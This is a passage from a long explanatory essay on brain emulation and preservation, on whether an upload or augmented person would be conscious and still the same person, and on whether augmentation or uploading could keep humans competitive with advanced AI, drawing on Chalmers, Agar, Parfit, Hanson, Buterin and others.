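Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. They took the connections and the number of synapses in each one from the map, and used software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. They assumed almost everything else, including that all neurons follow the same simple equation and stay silent until stimulated, and that every synapse is equally strong. The model had no hormones and couldn't learn.

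The team fitted only one number, the strength of a synapse, so that a strong taste of sugar made the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Experiments agreed with 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions, such as which neurons respond to a taste and which ones a fly needs for grooming. So the wiring alone seems to determine quite a lot about these behaviours. But they are simple responses that biologists already understood well, and most of the model's neurons did not fire during the tests.

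In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds, which some people called an uploaded fly. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. A few of the brain model's output neurons controlled what the body did, and separate software worked out how to move the legs. That software therefore produced much of the lifelike movement, and the brain model still had the same simplifications.

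Other models differ greatly in how much comes from a real brain.

| Model | Measured | Fitted or assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly visual system (2024) | Wiring of small regions | The same wiring repeats across the eye; training on film clips set the strengths | Cells detected the direction of movement much as real ones do |
| Larval zebrafish (2025) | Two hours of activity in about 70,000 neurons | A neural network learned to predict activity without using the wiring or a body | Short-term predictions of activity |
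| Mouse visual cortex (2020) | Types and numbers of cells, and data on typical connections | Individual connections, with strengths tuned to match recordings | Realistic responses to moving patterns |
| Rat cortex (Blue Brain Project, 2024) | Cell shapes and densities | 14.2 billion synapses, placed where computer-generated branches came close together | Activity similar to recordings |
| Human brain (Fudan University, 2024) | An MRI scan of one researcher | Nearly all connections between individual neurons | Five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed |

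The Fudan model has as many neurons as a human brain, but an MRI scan can't show individual neurons, so the researchers had to guess how they connect. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Even then, 14,000 GPUs took about ten hours to simulate five minutes. The model is good evidence of what computers can handle, but it captures very little of the scanned researcher's mind.

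In a human, researchers couldn't fill the gaps by recording the living brain. The largest recordings in mice measure about a million neurons twice a second. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion measurements a second, nearly nine million times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend using small animals to learn the rules by which a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour. Researchers could then apply those rules to scans of larger brains. Nobody knows whether this would be accurate enough to preserve a person's memories and character.

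### When could it happen?

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which extends his range almost to the end of the century. The optimistic budget requires costs to keep falling, since he puts the first human wiring map alone at about $100 billion.

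The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. These forecasts aren't independent, because an Allen Institute scientist worked with Schons on the 2025 report. Outside analyses such as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* rely mainly on the same report. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so there are few other experts to ask. Past forecasts have also been too optimistic. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, said a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years.

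Even the optimistic date is for the first human emulation, which Schons expects to combine data from many people. It would be a generic human mind without any particular person's memories. Uploading a chosen person would require a full scan of that person's brain and a reliable way to infer what the scan doesn't show directly.

AI could shorten these timelines, as PATHFINDER has already done for tracing. AI might also find the rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour, or design better microscopes. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process, because much of the work involves handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can go. If a project needs 10 years of analysis and 15 years of laboratory work, making the analysis a hundred times faster still leaves about 15 years. Finishing in under 8 years would also require doubling the speed of the laboratory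 work.

His argument is weaker if superintelligent AI runs automated laboratories. He attributes some of the delay to long training and the need for cooperation between disciplines, and such an AI might avoid both. But uploads would then arrive after the AI they were supposed to keep up with.

### Preserving a brain until the technology exists

People who expect to die before uploading is possible could have their brains preserved. The best-tested method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians pump a chemical fixative through the blood vessels to link proteins and hold the cells in place. They then add a kind of antifreeze and cool the brain to about −135°C, where it becomes a glassy solid without forming ice.

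A team at the company 21st Century Medicine used this method to win two prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation, for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. The judges took samples from across each brain, including any areas that looked damaged. The main test was whether people could trace the neurons' fibres through electron-microscope images without finding gaps.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has yet shown that a method preserves a whole human brain this well. The prize-winning team worked on animals in ideal laboratory conditions, but technicians working on a human patient must wait until after legal death. By then, the brain has started to break down, and it may be hard to get the chemicals to every part of it.

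McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 22 people who work in brain preservation. Most guessed that, even with prompt cooling, the chance of being able to trace 95 per cent of synapses would fall to 50 per cent between three hours and five days after the heart stops. All who answered thought it at least 50 per cent likely that researchers would preserve the wiring of whole human brains with the aldehyde method by 2040.

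Preserving the brain's wiring is useful only if that wiring holds the person's memories. Of 21 practitioners, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. But four said no indirect measure of preservation could convince them that the memories had survived. On average, the practitioners gave a 62 per cent chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025. That figure assumes that technology keeps advancing and the brains stay safely in storage.

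People who think preservation is hopeless rarely work in it, so these figures are probably too high. Surveys of outsiders gave lower estimates. The median neuroscientist gave a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that a patient preserved this well could ever be revived. A more direct test would be to read a memory from a preserved animal brain. Nobody has done this yet, but researchers working on it expect to succeed within five years.

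The aldehyde method also commits the patient to technology that doesn't exist, because no present treatment can undo the links it creates between proteins. A future clinic would have to scan the brain for uploading or repair it molecule by molecule. Freezing without fixatives might be easier to reverse, but it can shrink the brain so much that researchers can't tell whether the wiring is intact.

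### Preservation as a hedge

In 2026, advocates of brain preservation proposed it as an alternative to rushing superintelligence. If people who died before superintelligence arrived had some chance of revival, delaying it would harm them less.

Bostrom's simplest model, which compares 40 more years of life with 1,400 and accepts a risk of up to 97 per cent, can show how much difference this makes. Suppose that those who wait can all be preserved, and that each has a probability *q* of later reaching the same 1,400-year life through slower and safer research. The highest acceptable risk becomes

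1 − (40 + 1,400q) / 1,400 ≈ 0.97 − q

Each percentage point of confidence in preservation therefore lowers the acceptable risk by one point. With a 25 per cent chance of revival, the limit falls to about 72 per cent, and with a 40 per cent chance, to about 57 per cent. These limits are still very high, and the moral objections to the original model apply to them too.

The advocates argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to reverse ageing should also expect it to be able to revive a well-preserved brain. Uploading a preserved brain looks easier to them than rejuvenating a living body. This is plausible if the preserved structure contains the memories, but otherwise even a superintelligence couldn't recover them.

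Preservation would protect people from dying before the cures arrive, but not from an AI catastrophe, because an AI that killed everyone would be unlikely to keep the storage tanks cold. Preservation could make a catastrophe less likely only by persuading people to delay AI. Its advocates suspect that AI companies are in a hurry mostly for money and power, so they hope instead to weaken the public argument that more people will die with every delay. Preservation would have to become far more common to do that, since only a few hundred people are in storage.

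People would also have to want uploading. The practitioners thought emulation was the most likely way to revive today's patients, but they disagreed about whether the emulation would be the same person as the patient.

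## Would you survive being augmented or uploaded?

An upload could remember a woman's childhood and recognise her children even though she had died. Chalmers distinguishes two ways this could happen. The upload might not be conscious, or it might be conscious but be somebody else, as an identical twin is. A person who hopes to live on as an upload needs it both to be conscious and to be her. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the upload would be conscious, and a 50 per cent chance that a conscious upload would be her, she should put her chance of surviving at 40 per cent.

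### Would an upload be conscious?

Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a computer organised like a brain could be conscious. Biological theorists believe that only living things can be. Chalmers admits that nobody understands how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody understands how neurons do it either. His case for functionalism imagines a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced by devices. It runs roughly as follows:

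1. Each device responds to signals exactly as the neuron it replaces did.
2. The patient therefore behaves as she would have without the surgery, and keeps saying that she is conscious.
3. If she loses consciousness along the way, it either vanishes suddenly or fades.
4. It is unlikely to vanish suddenly, because one tiny replacement would have to make all the difference.
5. It is unlikely to fade, because she would then be badly wrong about her own experience while her mind worked perfectly.
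6. She therefore probably stays conscious until the last neuron has gone.

If her consciousness faded, she might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. He concludes that consciousness is preserved wherever the brain's organisation is preserved. He thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness, just as a simulated computer really is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

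The argument covers only perfect duplicates, so it might not apply to an emulation that left out hormones, as the fruit-fly model does. Its first premise is also false if neurons do something that no computer can calculate.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument against conscious computers in 1980. He imagined sitting in a locked room, receiving messages in Chinese and using a rule book to work out which symbols to send back. People outside think they are talking to a native speaker, but Searle understands no Chinese. He thought computers were in the same position. As *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* explains, he was criticising Alan Turing's proposal to test intelligence by conversation. The usual reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and still not understand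 the language.

A biological theorist can also reject the fifth premise. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease. Patients often notice what they have lost only when they fail at something, and a person with perfect replacement parts would never fail. People can be wrong about their own experience, as in Anton syndrome, where patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. Functionalists can reply that the damage has also upset these patients' reasoning, whereas the woman with the devices reasons as well as ever. So the disagreement is about whether a mind that works perfectly could make such a large mistake. Biological theorists can accept that it could, because they doubt that a system of chips has real beliefs.

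Later writers have given more specific reasons for doubt. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that consciousness may depend on the processes that keep a body alive, which a computer can simulate but doesn't have. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch think it depends on the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a brain or machine. An ordinary computer has much the same pattern whatever program it runs, so on their theory a computer running a model of a brain would have almost no consciousness, though chips wired together like neurons might still be conscious. Someone who agrees with Tononi and Koch could accept having their neurons gradually replaced by separate devices but refuse to be uploaded to a data centre.

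Turner and Schneider describe an experiment that might help, the "chip test", in which doctors replace part of a patient's brain with a chip and see whether she reports losing some aspect of her experience. A reported loss would be a good reason to avoid that chip, but it wouldn't prove that silicon can't support consciousness, because the chip might be a poor copy of the tissue. If she reported no loss, biological theorists wouldn't be persuaded, since a perfect duplicate would produce the same reports whether or not it was conscious.

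### Would it be you?

Suppose you have a twin who matches you molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences as you, but if somebody kills you and spares the twin, you are dead. So being exactly like you is not enough to be you, and Chalmers accepts that his argument about consciousness doesn't settle the question of identity.

On the biological view, a person survives only if their brain or body does. On the psychological view, they survive if their memories, beliefs and character continue in the right way. On the closest-continuer view, a person becomes whichever later being is most closely related to them, as long as it is close enough. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care about psychological continuity, which a person can have with more than one successor, and that identity itself doesn't much matter.

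The table applies these views to four cases, assuming that the uploads are conscious.

| | Biological | Psychological | Closest continuer | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan | You die | You survive | You survive | What matters continues |
| Scan that leaves the original alive | You are the original | Original and upload both qualify | You are the original | What matters continues in both |
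| Neuron-by-neuron replacement | You die at some unclear point | You survive | You survive | What matters continues |
| Destructive scan, two copies made at once | You die | Both copies qualify | Neither is you, because they tie | What matters continues in both |

The psychological view has trouble when two beings both qualify as you. They can't both be you, because then they would be the same person as each other, yet one could die while the other lived. An article from the Oxford Uehiro Centre compares this to an early embryo that splits into identical twins, which happens to about 1 in 200 embryos. Neither twin is the same individual as the original embryo, but it seems odd to say that the embryo died.

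Psychological theorists can add a rule that nobody survives if two beings qualify as the same earlier person. The closest-continuer view already has a similar rule. Both make survival depend on events that seem irrelevant. Suppose a technician scans you destructively and starts one upload. Under either rule, you survive. But if a colleague in another building starts a second copy at the same moment, you are dead, although nothing about the first upload has changed.

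Parfit used a similar case to support his view. If surgeons moved half of your brain into a new body and destroyed the other half, and the resulting person had your memories and character, most people would say that you had survived. If they moved each half into a different body and both operations worked, it would be strange to call this as bad as death. He concluded that what matters in survival can continue even if no later person is identical to you. This makes the prospect of two copies much less alarming, but it doesn't settle which of them would own your house. Chalmers notes that if the original is still alive, it is natural to think that the original keeps the house, the friends and the bank account.

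The scan that leaves the original alive is also the basis of an argument against destructive uploading. Both procedures make the same upload in the same way. If the upload isn't you while your body is in the next room, it is hard to see how killing the body could make the upload you. Chalmers thinks optimists should reply, as Parfit would, that you have two successors when the original survives. He instinctively leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is much more confident about gradual uploading.

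Professional philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 34 per cent favoured a psychological view of identity and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey had no question about uploading, but it had one about a machine that destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact copy from new matter. Of the respondents, 38 per cent called this survival and 31 per cent called it death. Among those who held a psychological view, 67 per cent called it survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who held a biological view.

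Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, questioned a broader group of 1,785 philosophers. This time 35 per cent said survival and 40 per cent said death. When asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, more than half of the respondents said death and only about a quarter said survival. These results are a reason for either side to be less than certain, though a poll can't show who is right.

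### Agar's wager

Agar thinks this uncertainty makes uploading a bad bet. He assumes that by the time uploading exists, medicine will be able to keep people healthy for a very long time and improve their brains without replacing them. Someone who declines to upload then has a long, good life whether or not computers can be conscious, while someone who uploads gains extra abilities if computers can be conscious but dies if they can't. Agar says that even someone 80 per cent confident that computers can think should decline.

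Whether this follows depends on how much better life as an upload would be. Let *p* be the chance of surviving the procedure, *B* the number of good years a person expects if they decline, and *U* the number if they upload and survive. Uploading gives more good years on average if

p > B / U

At 80 per cent confidence, *U* has to be more than 25 per cent larger than *B*. The figures in the table are invented.

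| Situation | Good years if they decline | Good years if uploading works | Chance of survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with ageing cured | 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% |
| The same, but thinks life as an upload would be twice as good | 1,000 | 2,200 | 45% |
| Dying within a year | 1 | 1,100 | 0.1% |
| Thinks there is a 70% chance that machines will soon displace biological humans | 300 | 1,100 | 27% |

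At 80 per cent confidence, only the person in the first row should decline. But Agar's 80 per cent is the confidence that computers can think, and an upload could be conscious without being the person who was scanned. If the chance of surviving is 40 per cent, as in the earlier example, the person in the second row should decline too.

Agar would dispute the second row. He argues that most of what people want, such as good health, a long life and the ability to learn languages easily, is available without uploading. He compares vast intelligence to a $100 million prize, which most people wouldn't value a hundred times as much as a $1 million prize. He thinks such intelligence could even be a loss, because a mind that had grown so much might stop caring about its own children. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replies that the risk of death is probably lower than Agar believes, and that people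 who had already enhanced themselves might want the further abilities much more than we do now.

Agar makes an exception for people who are dying, since they have little to lose. Schneider, who expects an upload to be only a copy, told Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that she might risk some brain chips if she had a month to live. People whose brains are already in storage have even less to lose, although a destructive scan would end any hope that future doctors could repair the brain.

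The last row depends on the assumption that machines would displace biological humans but not uploads. The risk of displacement is a reason to upload only if uploads would face less of it than biological humans. If uploads faced the same 70 per cent risk, their expected years would fall from 1,100 to 330, and the required chance of survival would return to 91 per cent.

Levy objected mainly to a principle in Agar's book, that any chance of death above zero makes uploading irrational. Crossing the road also carries some chance of death. An IEET article on the dispute adds that the principle would also rule out brain implants that Agar seems to accept, because they too might end consciousness if he is wrong about how the brain is organised.

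In *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters. He defended a high estimate by appealing to modesty, which requires taking seriously the possibility that informed and unbiased people who disagree with you are right. He asked readers to imagine a bet that pays a little money if their main philosophical beliefs are true and kills them if any are false. He was fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. The philosopher John Danaher objects in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) that this example only restates the wager. He also questions Agar's assumption that life extension will arrive before uploading. The choice depends on which treatments exist at the time, and if there is no cure for ageing, the person choosing may be closer to the third row than the first.

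A wager based only on years also leaves out how badly life as an upload could go. In a LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, one reader repeated a warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. Suppose the person in the first row gives this a 1 per cent chance and considers it as bad as 100,000 good years are good. That risk would cancel 1,000 expected years, more than the 880 that uploading offers at 80 per cent confidence. Another reader thought it confused even to ask for the probability of "really" going on. Parfit might have sympathised about identity, but whether the upload feels anything is a separate question that still matters.

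### Does augmentation avoid the problem?

Turner and Schneider argue that some kinds of augmentation could also kill a person, because she might not keep enough of her own brain. They imagine a product called "Merge", which gradually improves a customer's mental abilities and moves them to the cloud over five years. If the customer is her brain, she will die when too little of it remains, and no one will notice. Schneider calls this "brain drain".

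Keeping every neuron might not be enough either. On the psychological view, even a drug could end a person's existence if it radically changed their memories and personality. Turner and Schneider list two further possibilities. If people have souls, a customer would need a reason to think hers would stay with the enhanced brain. If the self is an illusion, as the Buddha taught, she has no self to lose and can judge the treatment by its other effects.

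The methods most likely to work soon look fairly safe by these standards. An implant with a thousand electrodes leaves nearly all of the brain in place, and adding neurons would remove none of it. Embryo selection determines which child is born, so it doesn't change anyone. Devices that take over the functions of existing brain tissue are riskier, and they would also make the largest difference.

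This is why Turner and Schneider advise against replacing brain tissue. Agar would allow people to replace outlying parts of the brain, such as those that process vision, but not the parts they need for conscious thought.

Turner and Schneider also reject the popular idea that the mind is a program. A program is abstract, like an equation, whereas a mind exists at a particular time and causes things to happen. This is a good objection to the idea as stated, but many advocates of uploading would say that a person is more like a running program, and a running computer is as concrete as a brain.

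Because experts disagree so much, Turner and Schneider want regulators to treat the dispute over identity like a medical risk. Sellers would have to tell customers about it, much as clinics offer counselling before a genetic test.

### Where does gradual change stop being survival?

Chalmers imagines that devices replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month. If he is the same person after each step as before it, he is the same person at the end. Anyone who thinks that one of the steps kills him can be asked about smaller and smaller steps, until they have to say that replacing a single neuron is fatal. Chalmers then speeds up the process to hours, minutes and seconds. There is no obvious speed at which it would start to kill the man, and at the limit it becomes an instant destructive upload.

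One objection is that the intermediate stages matter because each new part works alongside old ones. Similarly, if a ship's owners replace one plank at a time, many people call it the same ship, but they would call a copy built from scratch a new one.

Parfit imagined a similar series of small steps, in which surgeons replace a man's cells and change his memories and character a little at a time until he is exactly like Greta Garbo. No single step seems to kill him, but few people would say that he had survived as Garbo, so making every step small doesn't guarantee survival. Parfit thought that in the middle of the series, once we know how much of the man's body and mind remains, there is no further fact about whether he is still alive.

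Chalmers's patient is better off than Parfit's because his psychology stays the same throughout, whereas an augmented person's would change. Suppose that an ordinary adult keeps 98 per cent of their psychological connections to the past each year. After 50 years they keep 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. Someone who is upgraded every year and keeps only 80 per cent each time would have about 11 per cent left after ten years, a loss that would take an ordinary person about 110 years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how rapid augmentation could weaken those connections much faster than ageing does.

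We don't usually think that a woman of 70 has died since she was 20, so losing most of these connections can't always be fatal. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind, provided it happened one component at a time and each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before. Schneider would keep to slow, biological enhancements, though she adds that after several hundred years she might want a change enough to risk ending her existence. Neither gives a rate of change at which survival stops, and if Parfit is right, there may not be one.

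### What people who preserve brains expect

In their 2025 survey, McKenzie and colleagues also asked the brain-preservation practitioners what they thought of emulation as a way to revive them, assuming it was done as well as possible. Anyone who would never want to be preserved could answer as they thought a particular person who had signed up would. Of the 22 respondents, 16 (73 per cent) at least leaned towards expecting genuine revival, with their experience continuing, and 13 of those mostly or fully expected it. Five (23 per cent) at least leaned towards expecting that it would not be revival, including four who mostly or fully expected that, and one was unsure.

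These people are much more optimistic than philosophers, but they are not a representative group. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people, mostly from their own networks and from the speakers at a conference on the subject, and fewer than half replied. People who think an emulation would be only a copy have less reason to enter the field, and some who do enter it earn their living from preservation. In an earlier survey of people interested in being preserved, only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

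Testimony from the first uploads may not settle whether people survive uploading. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation would inherit its opinion from the person who was scanned, so an enthusiast's emulation would be enthusiastic about having survived, while a sceptic's would be uneasy to learn what it was.

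## Could either route keep humans level with AI?

A person could survive augmentation or uploading and still fall far behind AI. Many supporters of both routes want them mainly to prevent this. Jed McCaleb's *We have to Upgrade* (2023), a short post by a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, makes the case from four premises:

1. AGI is inevitable.
2. Humans, as they are now, would lose control soon after it arrived.
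3. It would be very hard to keep AGI aligned, meaning that it goes on pursuing what humans care about, because it would be far cleverer than its makers and would keep changing.
4. Even if humans could control AGI, they aren't wise enough to use it well.

McCaleb concludes that the future can't go well for humans unless they become superintelligent too. He puts his hopes in brain-computer interfaces because uploading seems further off.

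The fourth premise is a problem for him because an upgrade could also make cruel people more capable. He wants technology that would reduce fear and heal trauma as well as raise intelligence, but he isn't sure how it would work. One reader disputed the third premise, arguing that an AI system that cared about humans would want to keep caring and could maintain its own alignment. That helps only if the first such system starts out aligned.

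McCaleb guessed that learning how to upgrade people would take about 15 years. He expected AGI in three or four years and loss of human control two or three years after that, about six years in total. Counting from 2023, humans would lose control around 2029, and the upgrade would be ready around 2038. To finish in time, researchers would have had to work 2.5 times as fast as he guessed from the start. If they have only kept to his schedule since then, they would now have to work four to five times as fast.

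He hoped that more money, more researchers and help from AI would make the upgrade arrive sooner. Humans might also keep control for longer if AI research slowed down, or if competing AI systems held each other back. But if people can delay AGI by nine years, AGI is less inevitable than stated in the first premise.

Some readers who shared his worries thought 15 years was far too optimistic. One put the chance of an upgrade by then at essentially zero, because testing on humans could take 15 years even if researchers already had a method that worked in chimpanzees. Another had begun a neuroscience PhD hoping to enhance human intelligence within 15 to 30 years. He came to think it would take 50 to 75, and left to work on AI safety. He agreed that people needed time for enhancement, but thought the same effort would delay AI more than it would speed up the neuroscience.

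### Merging with the machines

Musk compares humans' prospects with those of gorillas and chimpanzees, which live in small parts of the world because humans, who are more intelligent, took the rest. In Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he says Neuralink's long-term aim is a "symbiosis" with AI that would spread intelligence widely instead of letting anyone monopolise it. *Humanity's Next Leap* notes that Sam Altman also thought a merger was inevitable, at least in 2017.

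Musk argues that people communicate with computers too slowly. Teslarati quotes him suggesting that a faster interface "maybe solves the control problem". According to Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, he said in 2024 that people average less than one bit a second over a whole day. Ma (2024) reported in *Fortune* that he also predicted someone with a Neuralink implant would beat a professional video game player within a few years. Such a win would show that the player could control a computer faster, but not that they could think better.

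These hopes already affect people's plans. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until implants can augment them.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, worries that people in a world run by machines might have no more say over the future than pets. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours about his essay *My techno-optimism*, he says this could happen even if AI killed nobody and produced no tyranny. He expects some kind of superintelligence to run the world, and would rather it were human.

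Buterin's essay describes several steps towards keeping humans level with AI. The first is ordinary software that keeps a person involved, such as an image editor in which an artist and an AI take turns revising a picture. The next is brain-computer interfaces, which he thinks could cut each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. People might then improve their brains biologically and eventually upload themselves. He also thinks this path could be a safer way to build advanced AI, because people who gave feedback at every step would have less reason to leave the planning to a machine. He admits that the path could be wrong and suggests exploring about ten different paths at once.

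Buterin's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, didn't find the life of a pet so terrible, saying he had enjoyed being a child even though he didn't understand what the adults were doing. Buterin replied that many people wouldn't accept such a life, and gave the example of those who have made tens of millions of dollars but keep working.

Erdscribe, an unofficial summary of Vitalik Buterin's views in early 2026, reports that he still wants to avoid a future in which AI retires humanity or some people permanently disempower the rest. It describes uploading and merging as long-term possibilities. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) also covers the risk of relying too much on automated systems. Merging could carry the same risk if the machine did nearly all the thinking.

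### The horse and the car

In *No Third AI Way*, Hanson argues that brain implants are mostly a false hope for keeping human jobs that AI or uploads could otherwise take. Whether implants help depends on whether the brain still does something that artificial hardware can't do as well. If it doesn't, employers can buy the hardware without the brain. Hanson makes an exception for a world with strong enough global coordination to reserve some jobs for humans.

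Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, when the Model T Ford went on sale. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would have built the racing car long before, even if work on the horse had started twenty years earlier.

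Like Bostrom, they doubt that getting information into the brain is the problem, since a screen already does it well. To do much better, an implant would have to write knowledge in whatever form the brain stores it and connect it with what the person already believes. Neuroscientists don't know how to do that. Even if a person with an implant could control ten computers at once, an AI system might control a million, and do it ten thousand times as fast.

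Some arithmetic shows why a human brain would hold back the machines attached to it. Suppose a project would take a person 100 days, and a machine can do 90 per cent of the work 260 times as fast (the speed Hanson imagined for an upload). The machine finishes its part in about eight hours, but the person still needs ten days. A machine that could do the whole project would finish in about nine hours. In general, if the brain does a share *h* of the work at its usual speed and the machine does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

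1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

| Share of the work that needs the brain | Speed-up with a machine 260 times as fast | Speed-up with an infinitely fast machine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.7 | 10 |
| 1% | 72 | 100 |
| None | 260 | No limit |

Once machines are very fast, improving them further hardly helps someone whose own brain still does a tenth of the work. A better interface doesn't help much either. If someone thinks for a minute between exchanges that take five seconds each, cutting the exchanges to a few milliseconds speeds up the person's work by only about 8 per cent.

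In the comments on McCaleb's post, Carl Shulman, who worked with Bostrom on embryo selection, made the same point about Musk's argument. He thought the bottleneck was the speed of human thought, since a helpful AGI would understand ordinary speech well. He expected the enhancements now available to keep people level with AI for no more than a few weeks or months, because AI systems would keep improving quickly while the brain stayed much the same. A human-AI combination would soon be effectively an AI system.

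An example shows how the period could be so short. If AI systems double their research output every four months, a treatment that doubles what a human researcher can do would delay by four months the moment when AI overtakes them. Even a tenfold improvement would gain only about 13 months. To stay level, people would have to keep improving as fast as AI does.

Combining people and AI can still be the best option for a while. Another reader of McCaleb's post linked to an essay that divides each field into three periods. Humans are better than AI in the first, people working with AI are better than AI alone in the second, and AI alone is best in the third. Wiblin thought the third period would soon arrive in most fields. He asked Buterin to imagine building a machine to fly from New York to London, and said that including a live bird would only slow it down.

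Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence depends heavily on understanding other people, which human brains evolved to do. AI developers also train their systems on large amounts of human text and video, so in a sense they are already building AI around human intelligence. This is a good reason to expect human minds to contain something useful. But a machine that has learned it from text and video may work without the person, and Buterin accepted that competition might eventually remove the human part.

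### What an upload could do

Uploading would replace the biological brain with a computer. In Hanson's 1994 scenario, an upload running at 260 times normal speed would experience about 260 years in one calendar year. He assumed that a brain at normal speed needs 10^15 instructions a second. By Schons's short calculation, it needs up to 860 times as much computing. If the upper figure is right, the tiny computer Hanson imagined would run a brain at less than a third of human speed. A larger computer could make up the difference, so the figure of 260 illustrates what uploading might allow and is not a limit.

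Gizmodo reports that Hanson later considered uploads running at speeds from a thousandth of the human rate to a million times faster, with hardware cost rising in proportion to speed. AI Impacts, in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, adds that cost stops falling in proportion for very slow uploads, because they need about as much memory as fast ones. Slowing an upload further therefore saves little money once memory is the main cost.

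The table compares an augmented human, an upload and an AI system that people designed without copying a brain.

| | Augmented human | Upload | Designed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Neurons fire fewer than a thousand times a second | Depends on the computer | Depends on the computer, but each thought may need less computing |
| Copying | About 20 years to raise and train another adult | As fast as factories can supply computers | As fast as factories can supply computers |
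| Editing | Surgery, drugs or genes, often hard to undo | Can test a change on a copy and return to a backup | Designers can also retrain or replace the whole system |
| Cost of running | Food, housing and medical care | Perhaps 20,000 processors at first | Far fewer processors for today's systems |

Copying may matter more than speed. If a company needed a thousand engineers, it could train one upload and copy her. Hanson also suggests copying whole teams that already work well together. Augmented engineers would each need their own treatment and training. Backups would also let an upload try a risky change to her mind and undo it if she disliked the result.

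Higher speed may bring only limited benefits, though. Hanson notes that the first uploads would mostly work with ordinary people and with physical processes designed for human speed, so thinking much faster might not be worth the cost. Experiments would also limit the gain. If a tenth of a project is laboratory work that nobody can speed up, an upload running at 260 times normal speed would finish the project only 9.7 times faster. The same limit would apply to a designed AI.

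Hanson also warned that an upload might go mad or become unable to learn after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. An upload running at 260 times normal speed would experience 500 years in less than two calendar years. It could restart from an earlier backup, but would lose whatever it had learned since.

At first, an upload's largest disadvantage would probably be cost. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour per processor, 20,000 processors would cost 40,000 dollars an hour, and by Schons's account the upload would still run slowly. The price would have to fall a thousandfold before the upload could compete with a person who charges 40 dollars an hour.

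### Why an upload could still lose

Hanson's 1994 article assumed that human-level AI would be very hard to write. Uploading would let people use the brain's software without understanding it, as programmers can move an old program to a new computer without rewriting it. If AI comes first, uploads will have to compete with systems that don't need to reproduce neurons.

A neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain could use far more computing power than its thinking requires. If Moravec's and Schons's estimates are both right, a well-designed program could think 86,000 times as fast as an upload on the same computer, or its owner could run 86,000 copies at the upload's speed. Moravec's figure was rough, so the real ratio may be much smaller, but even a hundredfold advantage would be enormous in a competitive market.

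An upload would also inherit biological limits, such as being able to hold only about four things in mind at once. Helm-Burger's *Digital humans vs merge with AI?* describes a strictly faithful emulation, which can change only as a normal brain does. It can't add neurons freely or use outside programs to adjust its own activity. Such a mind would be easier to recognise as human, but it would lose most of the advantage of being easy to edit.

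Uploads could relax these rules. Shulman thinks people might gradually enhance emulations into vast superintelligent minds, so he expects uploading to go much further than implants. An upload might first replace her simulated visual system with more efficient software, then her memory, then the way she plans. Each replacement would make her faster or cheaper to run, but also more like the AI systems she was competing with, so she might keep up only by losing most of what she had hoped to preserve.

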